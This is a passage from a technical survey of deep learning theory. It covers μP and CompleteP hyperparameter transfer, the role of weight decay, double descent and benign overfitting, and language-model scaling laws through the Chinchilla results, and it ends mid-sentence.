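Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not work as well. A language model's input weights are its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and these would learn 16 times more slowly than in the small model. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason why very wide networks with the usual settings and a tuned learning rate still did worse than μP networks.

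Other optimizers need learning rates scaled by different powers of the width. Under plain SGD, the gradients depend on the width, so making a network 16 times wider means multiplying the input layer's learning rate by 16, leaving the hidden layers' rate unchanged and dividing the output layer's rate by 16.

### Tuning a small model and training a large one

Yang, Hu and colleagues first tested transfer on a plain network with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192. With the usual settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over this range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest one. Under μP the best rate stayed the same. Yang and Hu had derived μP to get feature learning at infinite width, and the prediction that the best hyperparameters would also stay the same across widths came from that limit, before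 the experiments. The theory predicts how the best rate changes with width, but the rate itself still has to be found by search.

The larger tests used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. For each target model, Yang, Hu and colleagues searched for good settings on a much smaller proxy model and copied them to the target.

| Target model | Proxy | Cost of the search | Result with μP | Comparison |
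|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million weights | 4 million | same as tuning the target directly | median BLEU score 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | about one training run of the target | test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of a training run | validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with published settings |

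For the translation model and BERT-large, they also tried copying the proxy's settings without μP, and training diverged.

The GPT-3 proxy had a width of 256 and the target a width of 4,096, a ratio of 16 as in the example above. The search took 467 training runs with random settings, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the target was to train on 300 billion tokens. The relative cost of the search was therefore

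40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

The resulting model did about as well overall as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, it scored 72.0% without examples in the prompt, compared with 67.4% for the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model and 70.9% for the 13-billion-weight one. It did worse on some other tests.

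This comparison does not isolate the effect of μP. The new model encoded word positions differently from both the published model and the re-run, a difference Yang, Hu and colleagues discovered only after finishing the experiments. It also trained with 32-bit numbers, because training had kept diverging with the 16-bit numbers used for the baseline. The translation test is smaller but better controlled. It compared 64 trials on the proxy with 5 on the target, for the same total computation, and repeated the whole search 25 times. Searches on the proxy gave slightly better and more reliable results, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 against 33.62 for searches on the target.

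Yang, Hu and colleagues also used the rules in reverse. A language model in a separate project, with 6 billion weights, kept becoming unstable midway through training. They converted its settings to a model with 100 million weights, saw the same instability there, and solved the problem by retuning the small model.

The paper lists several limits. Dropout and other settings used mainly for regularization do not transfer well, because the right amount of regularization depends on both dataset size and model size. The proxy also needs a minimum size, for example a width of about 256. Transfer between different depths worked in some transformers, but the paper had no theory for it, and the best initial weight size did not transfer.

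### Scaling depth

Theorists later looked for similar rules for depth. In a transformer with L layers, each layer adds its output F(h) to a running signal h. One can multiply that output by a power of the depth:

h ← h + L^(−α) · F(h)

Before training, the outputs of different layers are unrelated, so their sum grows like √L, and α = ½ is enough to keep its size constant. During training, the layers change in a coordinated way, so their changes add up. If each F(h) changes by c, the running signal changes by L · L^(−α) · c, so c must be proportional to L^(α−1) to keep the total change constant as L grows. With α = ½, each layer in a network 64 times deeper can change only an eighth as much. In a very deep network, each layer then behaves like its own first-order expansion, as in lazy training. With α = 1, the amount each layer can change does not depend on the network's depth.

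Theorists disagreed about which value of α was better. Yang and others argued in 2023 that α = ½ worked best in practice and that hyperparameters could not truly transfer across depth for any α. Blake Bordelon and others found that α = 1 allowed better learning as depth grew. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested both values on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same across depths only with α = 1, so the team combined this value with matching rules for the other hyperparameters and called the result CompleteP.

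For models with 1.9 billion weights, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss when the models had the most efficient shape, and 34.4% less when they had 179 layers. The second saving is larger partly because Dey and colleagues tuned the settings on models with two layers, and μP has no rule for adjusting them to 179. The learning rate mattered much less when the models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common recommendation for using computation efficiently, but CompleteP still had the lowest loss.

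CompleteP may also change how engineers choose a model's shape. Many language models are about 100 times as wide as they are deep, following a 2020 study that used the usual parametrization. With CompleteP, models only ten times as wide as deep performed nearly as well as the best. Dey and colleagues suggest that deep models did badly in earlier comparisons because their hyperparameters were wrong for their depth.

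### Why small models are good enough

Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at a smaller width than the loss does. If both stabilized at the same width, a proxy wide enough to find the right learning rate would already be as good as the large model, and nobody would need to train the large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues called it a theoretical puzzle that the learning rate stabilizes first, because the infinite-width limit implies only that both stabilize eventually.

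Three years later, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate under μP converges to a nonzero value as width grows. It considers linear networks with L trainable hidden layers and fixed input and output weights. After one step of gradient descent, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. As the width grows under μP, every term beyond the linear one vanishes, so the loss becomes a parabola in η, whose minimum is easy to calculate. For a single training example whose squared entries average 1, the best rate in this limit is 1/L. At finite width m, the best rate differs from its limit by at most an amount of order 1/√m, so making the network 16 times wider shrinks this bound by a factor of four. Hayou also proves that the best rate converges for any fixed number of steps. With the usual parametrization, the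 best rate for the first step goes to zero as width grows.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, point out that convergence alone does not make transfer worthwhile. Let a be the difference between the best loss at width m and at infinite width, and let b be the same difference for the best learning rate. The loss is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so a learning rate that is off by b raises the loss roughly in proportion to b². Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of computation, tuning on a small model and transferring the result eventually beats tuning the large model directly exactly when b² shrinks faster than a. If a and b both shrink like 1/m, for example, ten times more computation reduces the excess loss by a factor of 3.2 with transfer and 2.5 with direct tuning.

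μP does not guarantee this condition. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on artificial data for which the best learning rate hardly changed up to a width of 8,192 and then jumped. An engineer who had tuned a narrower model would have had no warning.

For real language models, they split each weight update into the few directions that reduce the loss most and all the remaining directions. In transformers of different widths, the leading directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. The proposed explanation, still a conjecture, is that the leading directions determine the best learning rate, so a small model is enough to find it, and that the remaining directions give the large model its advantage. This fits their experiments with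 Adam and SGD, but with Muon, a newer optimizer, the loss reduction was spread over many more directions.

### Weight decay and other explanations

Yang, Hu and colleagues argued that μP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. In 2024, Katie Everett and others trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 26.8 billion weights, using four parametrizations. They found that all four allowed transfer if each layer had a suitable learning rate. The usual initial weights with layer-by-layer learning rates did as well as μP or better, so μP's smaller output weights were unnecessary.

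The layer-by-layer learning rates still rest on an assumption about how the weights and signals line up. In the derivation above, the changes to a neuron's weights all pushed its signal the same way. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested this assumption in Llama-type language models. They write the relative change in a layer's output Y as

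‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = A · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where A measures how much better the update ΔW lines up with the layer's inputs than the weights W do. The reasoning behind μP implies that A grows like √m. A network 16 times wider would then need relative weight updates four times smaller. In the experiments this was true only briefly at the start of training. A soon fell to about 1 at every width, which means that the relative updates should have been the same size at every width.

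Kosson and colleagues trace the failure to large batches. An update based on one token lines up perfectly with that token's signal, but the other tokens in the batch interfere. If their gradients are unrelated, each adds only about 1/√m as much at width m, with a random sign, so B tokens together add about √(B/m). With the paper's batches of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 2,048, the interference would be about 23 times as large as the token's own contribution. Gradients are more alike early in training, so the scaling rule's assumption holds for a short time. The effect disappears in the infinite-width limit because the batch size stays fixed while the width grows.

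The learning rate can still transfer because of weight decay. In the version built into PyTorch, a widely used software library, every step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the strength of the decay. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates, and the relative updates settle at a size proportional to √(ηλ). If engineers divide η by 16 and leave λ alone, the relative updates become four times smaller in the wider model, as μP prescribes, but in the longer runs the best learning rate did not transfer. If they also multiply λ by 16, which is called independent weight decay, the relative updates settle at the same size at both widths and the learning rate transfers well.

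Several groups had already found by trial that μP works better with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues attribute this to the weight decay cancelling μP's own scaling for most of the run. By their account, μP then only makes the steps smaller at the beginning, which resembles learning-rate warmup, the common practice of starting training with a low rate and raising it. When they replaced μP's scaling with an exponential warmup, the learning rate transferred too, though the warmup sometimes needed tuning and training was slightly less stable at high rates. A long linear warmup was not enough. All these experiments used AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay.

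Independent weight decay does not guarantee that the best learning rate transfers to larger models either. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) found that the best combination of learning rate and decay strength seemed to transfer, but the best learning rate at a fixed strength of 0.001 did not. With PyTorch's version of weight decay, the best learning rate for the smallest model was also not the best for the larger ones.

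The recipe of μP with independent weight decay usually works, but partly for a different reason from the one in its derivation. This weakens the case for the theory more than the case for the recipe, which Kosson and colleagues still consider valid and practical. CompleteP already includes the correction, since for a wider model it divides the hidden learning rate by a factor and multiplies the weight decay strength by the same factor.

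### Whether the theory was necessary

In *Quick paper review*, Chan objects that experiments or a toy model could have produced the same rule. The linear network above supports this objection, and Yang, Hu and colleagues use a similar network to explain the rule. The *Tensor Programs* theorems extend the argument to nonlinear networks of almost any architecture, for any fixed number of training steps, if the width is large enough. But the results of Kosson and colleagues suggest that language models stop meeting those conditions early in training, so the theorems apply to little of a real run.

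Engineers had also found part of the rule by experience. In 2020, OpenAI published settings for its GPT-3 models in which the learning rate fell from 0.0006 at a width of 768 to 0.00006 at a width of 12,288. The rate fell by a factor of 10 while the width grew by a factor of 16, though depth and batch size also changed. In 2024, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used small training runs, and no infinite-width theory, to fit a power law that gives a good learning rate for any amount of computation.

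The part of μP that held up in the work of Everett and others is that different layers need different learning rates. A sweep over a single learning rate cannot reveal this. A toy model could have, but the general theory came first, and the simple derivation became popular as a way to explain its result. The theory deserves credit for finding the rule, even though engineers can now justify it with much less mathematics.

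### Which laboratories use it

Kosson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, describe μP as a cornerstone of efficient large-scale training and list models whose developers used or may have used it.

| Model | Developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT (2023) | Cerebras, a chip company | published training recipe |
| MiniCPM (2024) | Tsinghua University and ModelBest | published training recipe |
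| Command A (2025) | Cohere | published training recipe |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | published training recipe |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Meta | an in-house technique called MetaP |
| Grok-2 (2024) | xAI | settings in the released configuration files |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | its technical report cites *Tensor Programs V* |

The four published recipes are good evidence that developers use μP. For the three largest developers, the evidence is indirect. Meta has not published enough about MetaP to show how closely it follows μP. The Grok-2 files suggest more strongly that xAI used μP, especially since Yang helped found the company in 2023. The citation in the GPT-4 report shows only that OpenAI knew the work, which some of its employees had co-written.

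Deep learning engineers told Chan that academic theories of training have not been useful for large language models, but these recipes seem to be a counterexample. Chan calls hyperparameter scaling the notable exception to the field's lack of practical results, and he has since taken a more favourable view of infinite-width theory. Simon and colleagues likewise count hyperparameter transfer among the few ways theory has begun to help practitioners. The engineers may also not think of μP as theory. Yang, Hu and colleagues released it as a software package that sets the initial weights and learning rates automatically, so an engineer can use the rule without reading about infinite-width limits.

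## Double descent

Wider networks usually do better, but the textbook account of model size gave no reason to expect this. In that account, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as a model grows. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly), and then falls again as the model grows further.

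The U shape comes from splitting the expected squared error on new data into three parts: noise in the labels, which no model can predict; bias, the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different training sets; and variance, the amount by which the individual models' predictions vary around that average. Small models have high bias and large ones were supposed to have high variance, so the best size was expected to lie in between. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

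"Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off" (Belkin et al., 2019) tested double descent on 10,000 MNIST digits, using the random features from Rahimi and Recht's 2007 paper. This model is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are fixed at random, so training it amounts to linear regression on N features. When many sets of coefficients fitted the data exactly, the paper used the one with the smallest norm. As N increased, test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve and peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify digits at all. It then fell below the lowest point of the U.

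Ordinary two-layer networks trained on 4,000 digits behaved similarly. Their test error peaked at about 40,000 weights (roughly 50 hidden neurons) because they had ten outputs to match for each image. By the same count, fitting ImageNet would take about a billion weights, so Belkin and colleagues thought the U-shaped curve still applied to many ImageNet models. But Inception V3, with roughly 25 million weights, had already fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels. Choosing the right class is easier than matching a thousand outputs exactly, so this count does not give the number of weights an ordinary classifier needs to fit its training data.

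### The order of discovery

Researchers observed the double descent curve almost thirty years before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and others fitted linear classifiers to artificial data, choosing the smallest coefficients that fit. They varied the number of examples instead of the model's size, and the error peaked where the number of examples equaled the number of coefficients. A year later, Manfred Opper and others gave the first theory, using methods from statistical physics. They proved that in certain settings, with infinitely many coefficients, the error falls as soon as the ratio of examples to coefficients moves away from 1 in either direction. LeCun co-wrote an analysis of the same effect in linear regression in 1991. In 2000, Robert Duin plotted error against the number of features on real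 data and obtained curves much like those later called double descent.

In October 2017, Advani and Saxe made the connection to modern networks in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. They calculated the whole course of training for linear networks and simulated nonlinear ones. In both, long training hurt generalization most when the number of effective parameters equalled the number of examples. Larger networks generalized better even without early stopping (ending training when the error on held-out data stops improving). In 2018, Stefano Spigler and others found a similar transition and compared it to jamming, in which loose particles lock together as they become more crowded.

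Belkin and colleagues posted their paper in December 2018, and the journal version appeared in July 2019. They named the double descent curve and argued that it was general, with examples from random features, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Experiments on modern deep networks followed at the end of 2019.

The 1990 calculation predicted these later experiments for linear models. It gave the position of the peak, and 28 years later the random-feature models, fitted by the same method, peaked exactly there. It was less of a prediction for neural networks, because the physicists had analysed models without trainable hidden layers and someone still had to guess that the result would carry over. In its original setting, the calculation was a retrodiction, since Vallet's experiment came first.

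Nobody seems to have chosen the size of a network because of double descent. Engineers made networks larger because larger ones worked better. In December 2019, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a post on the Alignment Forum, still credited Belkin and others with the discovery. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers might have missed the curve. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, and when they used richer models they added regularization. People who trained networks stopped early. The peak is also narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few sizes can easily miss it. Some methods have no peak. Loog and colleagues point out that Duin's curves for linear support vector machines, which look for the widest margin between two classes, had none.

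### Why the error peaks

Linear regression is enough to produce the peak. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, work out its error when both the number of coefficients p and the number of examples n are large. In the simplest case, each label is

y = x · β + ε

where the p entries of x are independent with variance 1, β is the list of true coefficients, and ε is noise. Let the signal ‖β‖² and the noise variance both be 1, and let g = p/n. The excess error is the expected squared error on new data minus the noise variance.

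If g is below 1, least squares has a single solution b. Its error is b − β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where X is the table of training inputs and ε now lists the noise in all n labels. This error comes entirely from noise, and its average squared length is about p/(n − p), or g/(1 − g).

If g is above 1, infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest. That solution lies in the n directions that the training inputs span. It can capture only the part of β in those directions, on average a share n/p of its squared length, so the bias is 1 − 1/g. The noise adds n/(p − n), which is the earlier expression with p and n exchanged. Together,

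excess error = g/(1 − g) for g < 1

excess error = (1 − 1/g) + 1/(g − 1) for g > 1

| g | Examples, if there are 1,000 coefficients | Bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.11 | about 1.01 |

The error is infinite at g = 1 in this limit. Reading the table from the bottom up shows that more data can increase the error, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 1,000 coefficients, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 909 raises the excess error from 1.5 to 10.1.

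Advani and Saxe trace the peak to directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. If the eigenvalue λ measures the variation along a direction, fitting the data completely turns label noise of variance σ² into an error of σ²/λ along it. With n examples, p coefficients and inputs of length about 1, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is close to (1 − √(n/p))². This formula gives 0.17 with twice as many examples as coefficients, 0.09 with half as many, and zero when the numbers are equal. Fitting small label errors at that threshold therefore requires huge coefficients. With more coefficients than examples, many directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and gradient descent never moves the coefficients along them.

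More features also allow a solution with a smaller norm. If a single example has label 1 and p features that all equal 1, the smallest exact fit sets every coefficient to 1/p. Its squared norm is also 1/p, which shrinks as p grows. Belkin and colleagues used random features to fit ten points on a line and found a scaled norm of about 695 with 40 features but 159 with 4,000. The 4,000-feature curve was also visibly smoother.

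### Benign overfitting

The example explains the second descent but not the success of large models. Always predicting zero has an excess error of 1, and for g above 1 the error in the table only falls back towards that level. With a stronger signal of 5, the error past the threshold has a minimum of about 3.5 near g = 1.8, compared with 5 for always predicting zero, but fewer coefficients per example would give an even lower error.

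Hastie and colleagues change the data so that the model's error behaves more like a network's. In one version, the model is given only some of the relevant features. Adding features then reduces the bias as well as the variance, and if enough relevant features were missing at first, the error can be lowest past the threshold. In another version, the labels depend on a few hidden factors, and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each new feature then adds information about the factors, and for natural settings the error keeps falling as g grows without limit. With many more features than examples, the best penalty on the coefficients is zero, so among these methods, fitting the noisy data exactly gives the lowest error.

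Theorists call this benign overfitting, after a 2019 paper by Peter Bartlett and others. The noise does little harm for much the same reason as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. Suppose a few strong features carry the signal and there are also D weak, irrelevant features, with D much larger than the number of training examples, n. The exact fit with the smallest weights can then use the weak features to fit the label noise, which adds only about n/D times the noise variance to the test error. With a hundred weak features per example, the added error is about 1% of the noise variance. This requires that the weak features not be so strong in total that the model also uses them to fit the signal.

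Benign overfitting therefore depends on the data as well as the number of parameters. Hastie and colleagues show that a well-chosen penalty always beats exact fitting when the signal is not concentrated in the directions in which the inputs vary most. The theory makes interpolation by a large network less surprising, but predicting whether it will be harmless on a given set of photographs would require knowing how signal and noise are spread over the network's features.

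### Deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested whether the peak occurs in the networks people use. They trained residual networks, plain convolutional networks and transformers of different widths, usually for far longer than practitioners would. In the best-known experiment, they trained residual networks for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with random errors in 15% of the labels. Test error peaked around the width at which the networks could just fit the data. This width was smaller than that of a standard ResNet18, the widest network in the series.

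Because training time also affects what a network can fit, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the weight count with effective model complexity. This is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. They conjectured that when the effective model complexity is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, any change that increases it lowers the test error. Under this conjecture, an increase may lower or raise the test error when the two numbers are similar.

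Longer training raises the effective complexity, so the conjecture also allows for a second descent over training time. The test error of a large network trained on noisy labels fell, rose as the network began to fit the noise, and fell again with further training. Medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data had a U-shaped test error curve and did best if training stopped early. For small networks, test error kept falling.

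Their summary of the experiments shows how much depends on label noise.

| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak by model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

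On CIFAR-10 without added label noise, the residual networks' test error only plateaued near the threshold. There was also no peak over training time in any of the noiseless experiments that were checked for one. Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the data, and that label noise is just a convenient way to make the data harder. This would fit the peak on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images in each.

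More data also made some models worse. A larger training set lowers the error curve overall but moves the peak to larger models, since fitting more examples takes more capacity. In German-to-English translation, transformers of certain sizes had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. Some convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels did not improve with four times as many images.

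These experiments support a qualitative rule better than a numerical one. Measuring a model's effective complexity requires training it on datasets of different sizes, which would already reveal the peak. The conjecture also does not specify how wide the critical region around the peak is, and it uses a heuristic threshold of 10% for "close to zero" error. It does correct an older view of capacity based on VC dimension. Changing the labels moves the peak but leaves VC dimension unchanged, so VC dimension cannot determine where the peak lies.

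Kernel theory suggests that test error may have more than one peak. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* derives additional peaks for wide networks whose number of parameters grows with the square of the number of training examples.

### Removing the peak

Most of the experiments left out regularization, and in linear regression a well-chosen penalty removes the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) study ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖b‖² to the squared error, where b is the vector of coefficients. For independent, normally distributed features, the best λ is the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by the squared length of the true coefficient vector. They prove that with this penalty, adding training examples never increases the expected error. They also prove that, with the best penalty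 for each model size, enlarging the model never increases the expected error when the models are fitted to random projections of the inputs.

In the regression example above, the best penalty gives an excess error of

(√(1 + 4g²) − 1)/(2g)

At the five values of g in the table, this is 0.41, 0.59, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.95. The error is lower everywhere and no longer peaks, so there is no second descent either.

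The theorems need strong assumptions. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues give a counterexample in which the noise varies from input to input, so more data hurts even with the best penalty. But they found that tuned weight decay smoothed out the peak in convolutional networks. Engineers can choose the penalty by trying several on held-out data, without knowing the signal and noise. Hastie and colleagues show that for ridge regression this works as well as the ideal choice when the dataset is large.

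Early stopping works for a related reason. In Advani and Saxe's solution, the noise along a direction with eigenvalue λ adds σ²(1 − e^(−λt))²/λ to the error at time t. With λ = 0.01, this eventually reaches 100σ², but at t = 10 it is only 0.9σ². The directions where noise eventually adds the most error are also the slowest to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the peaks in their deep networks often vanished with optimal early stopping, though one remained in residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise. They never saw more data hurt performance when stopping was optimal.

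### Counting parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) raised a different objection, about the horizontal axis, in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They re-examined the non-neural examples in Belkin's paper and found that the way of adding parameters changed at the peak. The decision-tree experiment first added leaves to a single tree. Once that tree fitted the data and could grow no further, the experiment added more trees and averaged their predictions. Averaging several trees reduces error for well-known reasons, so the second descent began where the averaging did. When Curth and colleagues switched from leaves to trees earlier, the peak moved or disappeared. The boosting experiment, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, had a similar switch.

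For linear regression, the switch is implicit in choosing the smallest solution. Curth and colleagues prove that past the threshold, this solution is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit on n combinations of features, which are chosen without using the labels. Extra features improve these combinations, but the labels still determine only n coefficients. When they instead measured complexity by an effective number of parameters, based on how each prediction depends on the training labels, the curves became U-shaped.

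This argument is decisive for trees, where the two halves of the curve belong to different methods, but weaker for linear regression. An engineer who adds features and refits with the same software still sees a peak, even if the number of features is not the best measure of complexity. The argument also agrees with Hastie's account, in which variance falls past the threshold because the solution becomes smaller. Curth and colleagues limit their claim to methods other than deep learning, so it does not explain away the peaks in residual networks and transformers. It does remove much of the conflict with classical statistics, which never required the raw parameter count to be the right measure of complexity.

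Wilson reaches a similar conclusion in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, where a linear model and a ResNet-18 both show double descent. He adds that PAC-Bayes bounds can also fall during the second descent, because larger models with about the same training error can be more compressible.

### Consequences for practice

The most direct advice is to avoid models that can only just fit their training data. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000, which passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely. If test error rises as a model grows and training error is just reaching zero, a much larger model may be a better remedy than a smaller one, which is the only remedy people would have expected from the textbook curve. Advani and Saxe had already recommended erring on the side of large models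 and pruning them later in a 2017 paper.

This advice changed little, because engineers were already using large models and choosing their settings on held-out data. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) concludes that larger models with early stopping usually perform best when labelled data are plentiful and fairly clean, but that model size must be chosen more carefully when labels are noisy. Someone who follows that practice will rarely encounter the peak. The theory is more useful for diagnosing problems, for instance when a team adds data to a fixed model, sees the error rise, and might otherwise blame the new data.

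Language models are even less prone to double descent as long as they train on each text once. Advani and Saxe explain that overtraining is then impossible, since every new example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true error. The model has no fixed training set to fit exactly. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and treats this as evidence against its practical relevance. It also credits double descent with prompting a useful re-examination of basic ideas about complexity.

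Double descent may matter again when developers run short of new text and have to repeat some of it. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) used the double descent curve to compare ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with discrete diffusion models, which learn to repair corrupted text. It studied models of different sizes on limited data. The diffusion models stayed underparameterized over a wider range of sizes.

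When only part of the training data is repeated, loss can also peak at an intermediate number of repeats. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), Hernandez and others showed in 2022 that the damage is concentrated in a particular range of repetition frequencies. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) confirmed this pattern in a controlled experiment that kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied only the number of repeats. In a run of 10 billion tokens, that 10% could be 100 million tokens seen ten times or 100,000 tokens seen ten thousand times. Loss was highest between such extremes, and larger models tended to suffer most from larger pools with fewer repeats. At the largest scale tested, the worst setting wasted about a third of the computation. The paper offers linear regression as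 a simple analogue, but the trend it reports with model size is based on measurements and was not derived from theory.

Modest repetition of a whole corpus seems harmless so far. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models with 47, 107 and 349 million weights on Polish texts from before 1918. A second pass lowered the loss by 0.093, 0.105 and 0.119 nats per token respectively (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so larger models gained more. About half of this gain came from the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls. The remedies for heavier repetition are again forms of regularization. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches worked better on repeated data, probably because their noisier gradients limit overfitting. Regularizing the word embeddings and packing the documents into new sequences on each pass also lowered the attainable loss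 and made more repetitions worthwhile.

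## Scaling laws and the theories behind them

When a language model is trained on each text only once, its test loss falls smoothly as the model, dataset and computation grow. Engineers plan training runs by fitting curves called scaling laws to these losses, and they need no theory to do so. Theorists have since proposed several explanations for why the curves follow power laws and what determines the exponents.

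### The first measurements

Theorists had predicted power laws long before anyone measured them across deep learning. For example, when you estimate a coin's bias from n flips, the typical error shrinks like n^−0.5 and the squared error like n^−1. In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and others used methods from statistical physics to derive that the error of more general learners shrinks like n^−0.5, n^−1 or n^−2, where n is the number of training examples.

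In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured the exponents for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each area they trained leading architectures on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the last, and looked for the best model size for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Error followed a power law in all four areas, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. At 0.35 it takes about seven times as much, and at 0.07 about 20,000 times. Theorists had predicted the form of the curve correctly 25 years earlier, but they had the wrong exponent.

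For translation, Hestness and colleagues tried to match the theory's assumptions by keeping the network's size fixed. As the theory predicts, the error of networks with 17 and 48 million weights levelled off when they ran out of capacity, but the exponents were 0.36 and 0.30 instead of 0.5. When the networks could grow with the data, as they usually do in practice, the exponent was only 0.128. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without changing its slope.

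Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements to transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three laws, each for the case where only one resource limits the loss:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050

Here N is the number of weights excluding embeddings, D is the number of tokens, and C is the computation in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

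### Dividing the computation

Training takes about 6ND operations. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and computing the gradients takes about twice as much work again. For a fixed amount of computation, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best choice was

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

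An engineer with a hundred times more computation should then make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links this advice to the development of large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion. In one of their methods, they fixed the amount of computation, C, trained models of many sizes with it, and noted which size had the lowest loss. They repeated this for larger values of C and found that model size and data should both grow roughly as C^0.5. With a hundred times more computation, the model should be about ten times larger and trained on about ten times as much data.

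Hoffmann and others then tested the forecast by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. This took about the same computation as Gopher, then DeepMind's largest language model, which had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%. This was a successful prior prediction with large practical consequences, but it came from a fitted curve.

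Hoffmann and others also fitted one formula to the loss as a function of both quantities:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla this gives

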